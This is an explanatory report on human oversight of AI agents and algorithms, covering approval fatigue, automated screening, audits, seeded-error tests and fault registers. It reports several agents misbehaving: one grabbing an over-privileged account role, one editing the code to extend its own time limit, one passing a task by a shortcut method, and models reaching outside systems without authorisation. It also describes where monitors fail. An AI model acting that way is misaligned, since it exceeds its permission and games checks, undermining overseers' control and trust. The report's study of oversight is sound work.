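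Most overseers in the earlier cases judged one output at a time, such as a risk score or a decision to remove a post. An agent's overseer also has to judge the actions behind the output, because a satisfactory result can come from an action nobody authorised. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a case inside the company. Someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records, but the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the account. Automated screening blocked the attempt. If it had succeeded, the user could have read the records as intended, so checking the result alone might not have revealed the problem.

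Small chances of error also add up. If a task has 20 steps and each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, about 18% of such tasks will contain at least one mistake. Later steps may build on those mistakes.

### A laboratory that tests agents

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there test whether agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can do ordinary research tasks by methods that a scientist would accept. The team writes the tasks, runs the agents under fixed conditions, and examines their results and logs. Passi and Singh observed the team's discussions and talked to its members about what had gone wrong. They use the laboratory to illustrate three kinds of oversight: auditing an agent's work afterwards,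 watching the agent while it works, and steering it beforehand.

An audit revealed the clearest failure. The team had video of fruit flies near a small light that switched on and off, and tracking software had estimated each fly's speed in every frame. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across all the flies. It passed because it produced a tidy file with figures within the accepted margin of error.

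When the team reviewed the agent's steps, they found it had used one fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

The method matters even when the answer is right. Suppose the light makes five flies speed up by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 millimetres a second. The average is 5, and an agent that looks only at the third fly also gets 5. If it picks the fifth fly next time, it will report 9. Even a correct average doesn't show that one fly barely responded.

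Auditing AI agents depends on records that people can follow, but these can be long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents worked together to find which two US presidential birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper. Asking an agent to explain its work is quicker than reading the records but less reliable, because the explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

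Watching an agent as it works is even harder, since the user has to understand each step before the next one begins. Ryo looked for a few signs that would reveal a serious mistake. In a task about how flies walk, he plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's front legs alternate, so if the two lines rise and fall together, something has gone wrong.

The plot cannot show every fault. Some programming languages number the first frame of a video 0 and others number it 1. If an agent overlooks the difference when it moves data between them, every label shifts by one frame, but the program still runs and the plot still looks plausible.

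Steering includes restricting what an agent can do and telling it how to do the job. The team disagreed about how much to tell it. The project's supervisor worried that detailed instructions would "smuggle a solution" into the test, and the agent would get credit for the scientists' own method. With short instructions, the agent had to guess more, and in one small trial it did slightly worse, but detailed instructions cost more to run. Outside a test, a scientist has no reason to withhold the method, but writing out every detail can take up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

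Passi and Singh argue that companies often give users a pause button or an approval prompt without enough information to know when to use it. They recommend letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They also want employers to decide in advance who can stop an agent, withdraw its passwords or demand its records. The fieldwork supports these proposals with well-described failures, but it does not show how often such failures happen. The team was also looking for mistakes, so it probably found some that an ordinary user would miss.

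### How software developers check agents

Developers who use agents in their everyday work have less time for such audits. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve worked for Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents daily.

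The people supervising AI agents did much of their oversight before the agent started. Some wrote standing instructions or listed things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. They discussed a plan with the agent and often divided a large job into small pieces that they could test separately. One developer had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it might make an important technical decision and contradict it hours later.

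The developers rarely watched the agent at work, perhaps because small tasks finished quickly. One developer found it better to stop an agent that went off course and start again with new instructions than to correct it midway.

The developers talked most about reviewing finished code. They found an agent's code harder to understand than their own, and there was a lot of it. When they asked the agent to fix one fault, it sometimes changed other parts too, so they had to review everything again. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Others let agents work almost unchecked on prototypes, where a mistake would do little harm.

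Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used to make reviewing manageable. The last column of the table gives one way each shortcut could let a fault through.

| Shortcut | Work it saves | How a fault could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a record of what it did | Following each step | The agent departs from the plan |
| Taking passed tests as proof that the code is correct | Reading the code | The tests leave out the case that fails |
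| Skimming the code and the agent's summary | Reading closely | A small error looks normal |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Learning the subject | The developer cannot recognise a mistake |

These shortcuts are sensible when a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. The fruit fly task shows the danger of relying on tests, because the agent's result passed one. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is a form of automation bias, and people who do so lack the independent knowledge that helped hotline staff in Allegheny County. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave the same request to two agents and was more confident if their answers matched, but both agents can make the same mistake.

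The interviews show how some experienced users worked in mid-2025, but they don't measure how common each habit was. Agents now take on much longer tasks, and a quick look at the end is less adequate for these. Passi worked on both studies, so their similar lists of oversight practices don't independently confirm each other.

### Why a 97% approval rate is ambiguous

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission by default before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

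A high approval rate may mean that the agent is reliable. Suppose it makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A careful user who rejects exactly those 30 and a careless user who rejects 30 at random both approve 97%, but the careless user stops only about one harmful action on average. To tell these users apart, someone has to know which requests were harmful.

Anthropic ran what amounts to a seeded-error test of people supervising a coding agent. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

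This is strong evidence that careless approval is common, although the testers had no real project to protect and may have been less careful than at work. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect differences between people, if those who clicked fastest got through the most requests. Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity from these results.

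The same users rejected plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval. Some rejections may only mean that the user preferred another approach. But the difference suggests that people pay more attention when they have a real choice than when they receive another routine request.

People also supervise agents by interrupting them, not only by approving their actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

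Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, since 32% of interruptions, the largest share, were to correct the agent or supply missing technical information. But 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input. The figures do not measure how many harmful actions people noticed in time.

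### The time it takes to approve everything

An agent that asks for 200 approvals a day, at 30 seconds each, takes up 100 minutes of its user's time. According to Anthropic, people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If a user spreads those hours evenly over five days, approvals would take more than 40% of the time, with a new request every 72 seconds. Supervising three such agents would take five hours a day.

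A person can read a short command in 30 seconds, but often needs longer to open the files it would delete and check whether anyone uses them. If a proper check took two minutes, checking one agent's 200 approval requests would take six hours and 40 minutes. Many users avoid this work by turning the requests off, and by summer 2026 a quarter of Claude Code sessions began with them off.

### Alternatives to constant approval

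The simplest remedy is to ask users for approval less often, and only for decisions that matter. The testers' falling catch rate and users' greater scrutiny of plans both support this. Anthropic argues that laws should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the time budget supports its argument. However, simply removing requests leaves users unprotected against harmful actions that nobody notices.

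Limits set in advance do not depend on the user paying attention. An employer can keep an agent out of certain folders, cap its spending or run it in a sandbox, which isolates it from other systems. Anthropic rates its sandbox as safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new capability and tasks that need network access break the isolation. Anthropic gives no figures for how much harm the sandbox prevents.

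Agents must also be unable to change their own limits. Passi and Singh describe how the company Sakana AI tested a scientific research agent with a time limit on its experiments. When experiments took too long, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making them faster. Users can weaken limits too. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had created standing permissions for certain commands, many so broad that they allowed almost anything.

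Undo functions make mistakes less harmful. Software developers already use version control, which records every change to a project's files and lets them restore an earlier version. Claude Code's automated screening therefore skips edits inside the project folder. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer).

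At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would take one or two irreversible ones. Checking each of these for five minutes would take its user about eight minutes a day, instead of 100. But these actions are hard to identify beforehand. Anthropic's figure comes from an AI model's judgement of single actions with limited context, and some of the actions may have been simulated. An undo function helps only if somebody notices the mistake. The laboratory could easily have rerun the fruit fly analysis, but nobody knew that it needed to until the audit.

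Automated screening has the most direct evidence. A separate AI model examines an agent's proposed actions and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again. In Anthropic's experiment, screening blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Screening stopped 800 dangerous commands that a person had approved, while people stopped six that screening had allowed.

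An earlier version performed less well on real mistakes, missing 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped while working for Anthropic employees. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screening model detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up some proposed code changes does not give permission to overwrite the project's history.

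An agent that takes 200 actions a day would take 4,000 over 20 working days. If ten were dangerous, a user as observant as the testers would spend 33 hours on approvals and stop one or two of the ten. The screening model would stop eight or nine, but it would also block about 16 safe actions. A user who checked every request carefully might do better than the model, but few people could keep that up for 4,000 requests.

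Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with screening. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model judged the harm.

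In August 2026 Anthropic made screening the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscriptions, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

These measures work best together. Limits can rule out the worst actions, version control can reverse most of the others, and screening can cover much of what remains, leaving people time to examine a few irreversible decisions properly. They don't replace an audit of the work itself. For example, using one fly to represent a group is not a dangerous command, so there would be no reason for screening to block it.

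### Outside checks on a developer's monitoring

When screening replaces a user's approvals, the user depends on the developer's evidence that the screening works. Outsiders provide some of that evidence. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's screening with artificial examples of harmful actions. Anthropic then improved the system, and the share of these examples it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

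Outside review can also reveal where a company has failed to look. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what its models did.

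According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and then found a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed, finding no further incidents as serious as the first four.

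A person reading one transcript a minute would need about a century of working time to read 9.2 million, so monitoring on this scale has to rely on software. People still have to decide which records the software searches, and the first search went wrong at that step.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the risks from its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on the company's internal risk report from August and did not test its monitoring themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms for future reviews.

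## Research needed to make oversight work

Most of the organisations described so far know little about how well their oversight works. They could not say how many errors their overseers catch, whether extra time would help, or how many harmed people never complain. Researchers could find out, and some of these questions have already been answered in airport security.

### Questions that researchers have proposed

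Gaube and colleagues divide the open problems into operational, socio-technical and governance challenges. The operational ones concern what overseers need to see and do. Signs of trouble may appear in several components at once or only in totals, so designers have to decide which signals go to a caseworker and which to a technician. Repairs are similarly difficult because the fault may lie in the model, a supplier's data or the software that connects them.

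The socio-technical challenges concern when it is reasonable to ask a person to oversee an algorithm. Productivity targets can reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. Overseers' skills can also fade, as Bainbridge warned. Nobody knows how much unaided practice overseers need to stay competent, and a short experiment cannot show how much is enough.

Governance challenges include telling whether oversight works and deciding what to do where it can't work. Regulators lack workable criteria for judging compliance, and attackers may target the oversight itself.

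According to Langer and colleagues, a working group at the Dagstuhl seminar suggested evaluating oversight by comparing an AI system's performance with and without it, and by recording overseers' knowledge, motivation and mental workload. The group also proposed measuring costs and how long an intervention takes to resolve a problem. Another group recommended simulations and long-term studies. The seminar's report gives no sample sizes or pass marks, so researchers still have to design the studies.

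### A template for documenting oversight

Anyone who wants to test an oversight arrangement first needs a clear description of it. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for this. It starts with the task, the AI system and its known weaknesses, the people who use it and the organisation's rules. For each layer of oversight, it then sets out what the overseers are meant to achieve and what tools, skills and authority they have. The last part covers which signals they monitor and how often, how they assess risk and decide, and how they can intervene.

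Members of the team filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The air traffic example, like the hiring one described earlier, showed that responsibility could be unclear, in this case between controllers and their supervisors. It also described the basic backup system that many air traffic organisations keep, which can do just enough to land every aircraft safely.

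Insulin delivery is unusual because the overseer is normally the patient, or sometimes a parent or school nurse. A pump adjusts the dose using continuous glucose readings, often while the patient is asleep. The overseer has to notice when the readings conflict with symptoms such as shakiness, but may trust the device over the symptoms.

The trial showed that the template suits very different fields and can reveal gaps in responsibility. Good answers required a mix of people who knew the job, the technology and governance. But the template's designers tested it themselves, and they did not measure whether it helped anyone catch more errors. An organisation could complete the whole template and still have overseers who miss most faults.

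### Seeded-error tests at airports

Airports run seeded-error tests on a large scale. X-ray machines add stored images of bombs, guns and knives to the pictures of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the machine immediately shows whether the threat was an added image. If it was, the screener checks the bag again with the added image removed.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to distinguish good screeners from poor ones. They measured how well the scores did this by their reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7 is adequate for comparing groups, but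 decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, need at least 0.8.

A standard formula predicted accurately how reliability rises with the number of images. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. Doubling that number would raise reliability to about 0.82, and reaching 0.9 required 357 images. By the last half-year, even 0.7 required 189 images, because average scores had risen and screeners differed less. The screeners may have become more skilful or learned to recognise the stored images.

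The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Across 1,184 of these tests, screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. But screeners found only 79% of the covert items, a lower rate than for the projections. Seeded-error scores are therefore a better guide to who performs well than to how many real threats a screener will find.

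One reason may be that some projections look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked screeners to rate a representative sample. According to Buser and colleagues' summary, about a third looked unrealistic. Monichetti and Snyder (2000) had already set out a plan for the US aviation regulator to compare how screeners respond to projected and real threats, in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*.

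A benefits agency could use the same method by mixing 400 files with known errors and 400 correct files into its reviewers' work. If reviewers catch about 60% of the errors, 400 files with errors are enough to estimate that rate to within about five percentage points. The agency could use the correct files to measure false alarms, which the airport study could not do because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. Reviewing all 800 files at six minutes each would take 80 hours. Preparing them would probably take longer, because experts have to agree on the right answers and the agency has to make sure that no decision in a test file reaches a real person.

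The main threat to validity is that seeded errors may differ from real ones, because test designers can only plant the kinds of error they have thought of. Seeding also makes errors more common, which tends to make people better at finding them and is partly why airports use it. If a system is wrong 2% of the time and the agency seeds errors into another 3% of cases, the agency learns how reviewers perform when about 5% of outputs are wrong. Experts could check whether the results hold for ordinary work by reexamining some real cases that the reviewers have already handled.

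### Trials of review time, caseload and staffing

European rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes before a break or a change of task. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a four-month trial in which 50 screeners were randomly assigned either to keep to this limit or to be allowed to work for up to 60 minutes. The hit rate of the group allowed longer sessions fell during a session only when they were checking many images per minute. They also worked faster and sent fewer bags for a hand search as time passed, which suggests that they became more reluctant to flag bags, not worse at recognising threats. They reported no more distress than the other group. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, mentions an earlier airport study in which hit rates began to fall after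 ten minutes when the workload was high.

The trial is weaker evidence about workload than about session length, because the researchers did not randomise the number of images per minute. Screeners could also stop when they felt tired, so the results for the last minutes of long sessions come from people who still felt able to continue.

Differences between screeners explained about 10% of the variation in hits, while time, workload and the other measured conditions explained less than 2%. A trial of review time should therefore compare each reviewer with themselves. Suppose 20 reviewers spend one month at six minutes a case and another at 12, in random order, and 3% of their cases contain seeded errors. They would see about 750 seeded errors at the faster pace and 375 at the slower one. If the extra time raised the hit rate from 60% to 70%, the trial would have roughly a 90% chance of detecting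 the improvement. The agency would need to pay for about ten extra months of one reviewer's work, because reviewers handle half as many cases at the slower pace.

A staffing trial could randomly assign some cases to one reviewer and others to two who work separately. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%. The real figure would probably be lower, because both are likely to miss a well-hidden error. Double review costs twice as much, so the trial should also test a cheaper alternative, such as giving a second reviewer only the flagged cases.

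Researchers could test feedback in the same way. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) describes an experiment in which feedback on past decisions helped people make better ones. An explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people recognise the bias, but their decisions did not improve on average.

Caseload affects motivation as well as accuracy. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline marks or on answers where they expected the system to be weak. A trial could measure which approach finds the most errors, which the workshops didn't do.

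The main threat to all these trials is that people behave differently when they know researchers are watching. A trial of a few weeks also cannot detect carelessness that develops over a year. Software should allocate cases at random, because the results would be misleading if managers gave harder cases to reviewers with more time.

### Random audits of unchallenged decisions

As with removed posts, a random sample of the decisions that nobody challenged can show how many errors complaints miss. Experts would decide each case again without seeing the original decision.

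Suppose an agency makes a million decisions, receives 10,000 complaints and upholds 4,000 of them. Experts re-examine 2,000 of the other 990,000 decisions and find 32 wrong, or 1.6%. That implies about 16,000 undiscovered errors, with a plausible range of roughly 11,000 to 22,000. Complaints would have uncovered only about one error in five. If two experts spend an hour each on every case, the audit takes 4,000 hours, or two to three years of one person's work.

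The experts' mistakes are the main threat to validity. If the experts marked 1% of the correct decisions in the sample as errors, they would add about 20 false errors to the 32 real ones and inflate the estimate by more than 60%. A third expert should therefore examine every decision that the first two call wrong, and some of those they accept.

Files can also lack the evidence that would show a decision was wrong, such as a payslip nobody requested. The auditors could contact the people in the sample, although those who reply may differ from those who don't. Affected people may also notice harms that experts would not think to look for. At the Dagstuhl seminar, the computer scientist Motahhare Eslami presented WeAudit, a platform that helps users of algorithms investigate and document such problems together.

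### Tracking faults until repair and repayment

A register could record, for each confirmed fault, when someone reported it, when the organisation confirmed and corrected it, when somebody checked that the correction worked, how many people the fault harmed, and how many of them received redress. The main measures would be the share of faults corrected and the share of harmed people compensated within a fixed period, such as a year.

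These shares must include cases that are still open. If an agency closes 50 easy faults in ten days each and leaves 50 difficult ones open all year, its average time to close a fault is still ten days, because the average omits the open ones. The register would cost little to run. At half an hour per fault, 400 new faults a month would take 200 hours, or the work of one or two people. Finding and compensating the victims costs far more, but that expense is part of redress rather than measurement.

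The main threat is that organisations may record a fault as fixed too early, as Waymo's first school bus update illustrates. The same problem occurs in software security. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading AI models to repair six serious software flaws under varying conditions. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without changing how the software behaved. Some repairs passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The researchers, who work for the security company 1Password, chose complex flaws, so simpler repairs may succeed more often. An outside auditor could examine a random sample of the faults an organisation has marked as fixed, and ask some of the victims whether they have been paid.

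### How backlogs grow

Finding more faults helps people only if someone can repair them. If an organisation confirms 400 faults a month and fixes 250, the backlog grows by 150 a month, or 1,800 a year. If the backlog started at zero and staff fix faults in order, a fault confirmed at the end of the year will wait about seven months. The organisation could still truthfully report that it fixed 3,000 faults that year.

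Better detection alone makes the queue longer. If the organisation confirmed 500 faults a month, 3,000 more would be waiting after a year. To clear the original backlog of 1,800 within the following year, it would have to fix 550 a month, more than double its previous rate. Until then, staff should deal with the most harmful faults first, even if that makes their monthly totals look worse.

Software flaws found by AI are a current example. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to its models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic reports some of the flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, and lists them in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 2 November the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic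 had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. The September figures below come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

| Project Glasswing | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All findings, including unconfirmed ones | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
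| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |

At 15 fixes in about eight weeks, the 4,866 flaws would take almost 50 years to clear. The true pace is probably faster. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity, traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marked fixed, and noted that Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. The ledger therefore probably exaggerates the backlog, but the number of flaws waiting has clearly grown.

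People who can confirm flaws are also scarce. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws but manually reviewed only about 6,000. According to Poireault, the company has since sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for all its findings, which leaves the checking to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 25 of them by early November. Nineteen were not security flaws, and the other six were of low severity.

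Delay also wastes work. Between September and November, duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck attributes the rise to delay, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to report it first.

### Requiring tests before deployment

Walter, then an economist at the German research institute ZEW, proposed in 2023 that the AI Act should require a test of human oversight for every high-risk use. The simplest version compares the results under human oversight with what they would have been if nobody had intervened. The reviewers in the example of a million decisions, who corrected 600 errors but changed 2,450 correct decisions to wrong ones, would fail. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine called for randomised trials as part of the safety assessments that high-risk systems already need.

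The two proposals differ on what should happen when human oversight fails. Walter would stop relying on oversight that does not prevent harm, and would have the law limit or prohibit it. The article argues that if overseers cannot prevent a system's biases, nobody should use the system in its current form. The article's rule is safer, because removing ineffective overseers does not make a harmful system acceptable. But Walter's rule makes sense if the system itself works well and only the overseers make it worse.

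Small organisations could reasonably object to the cost of testing. A few hundred hours of testing is a minor expense for a system that makes a million decisions a year, but not for a clinic that uses one on 50 patients. The provider could run the main test with typical users, and large deployers could repeat it with their own staff. Small deployers would then rely on results from people who may have had more time or training than their own staff.

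Critics can also object that a test creates artificial conditions. The two hiring experiments described earlier gave very different results, which suggests that the design of a test can determine its outcome. Participants may also try harder than they would in routine work. This makes a pass weak evidence that oversight will work in practice. But overseers who fail when they are fresh and know they are being tested are unlikely to do better after months of routine work. A test before deployment is therefore most useful for rejecting bad arrangements, and those that pass should be tested again with seeded errors during normal use.

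A provider could game the test by choosing obvious errors and exceptional reviewers. To prevent this, an independent body could write the cases, keep them secret and choose reviewers at random from the staff who will do the job. The body would have to replace the cases often. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year, but scores still rose so much that the test became less informative. The pass mark must also take account of false alarms.

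The case for compulsory tests is strongest where errors are serious or numerous and experts can agree on the right answer, as with detecting bleeding on a head scan or calculating a benefit. It is weaker for hiring, where people disagree about what a fair result is. Regulators could still require employers to state which standard of fairness they use and publish the results, without setting a single pass mark.

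### Access and funding

All these studies need access to deployers' staff and records, and deployers have reasons to refuse. An audit that finds 32 wrong decisions gives 32 people evidence for a claim against the deployer. Allegheny County shared its data voluntarily, but researchers who depend on voluntary access will mostly study organisations that expect good results. Lawmakers could require welfare agencies, hospitals and large employers to give approved researchers the kind of access that the Digital Services Act provides. Public bodies could also make testing a condition when they buy software. To protect privacy, researchers could work inside the deployer's own systems and take away only totals. Both sides should agree before the study begins that the deployer cannot block publication.

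Langer and colleagues report that researchers at the Dagstuhl seminar considered applying for EU and Australian grants and for support from COST, a European programme for research networks. The researchers also discussed a partnership with the Dutch national police and planned a software toolkit for testing oversight. Grants suit trials with a clear end, but a fault register has to be kept up for as long as the system is in use.

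Dividing the costs according to who benefits would be fairest. Deployers should pay for seeded-error tests, audits and registers as part of the cost of running an algorithm. If a regulator chose the auditors and paid them from a fee charged to deployers, auditors would have less reason to please the organisations they check. Public research funds should pay for trials of review time and staffing, because a good trial in one welfare agency could help hundreds of others, and no single agency has much reason to fund one alone.
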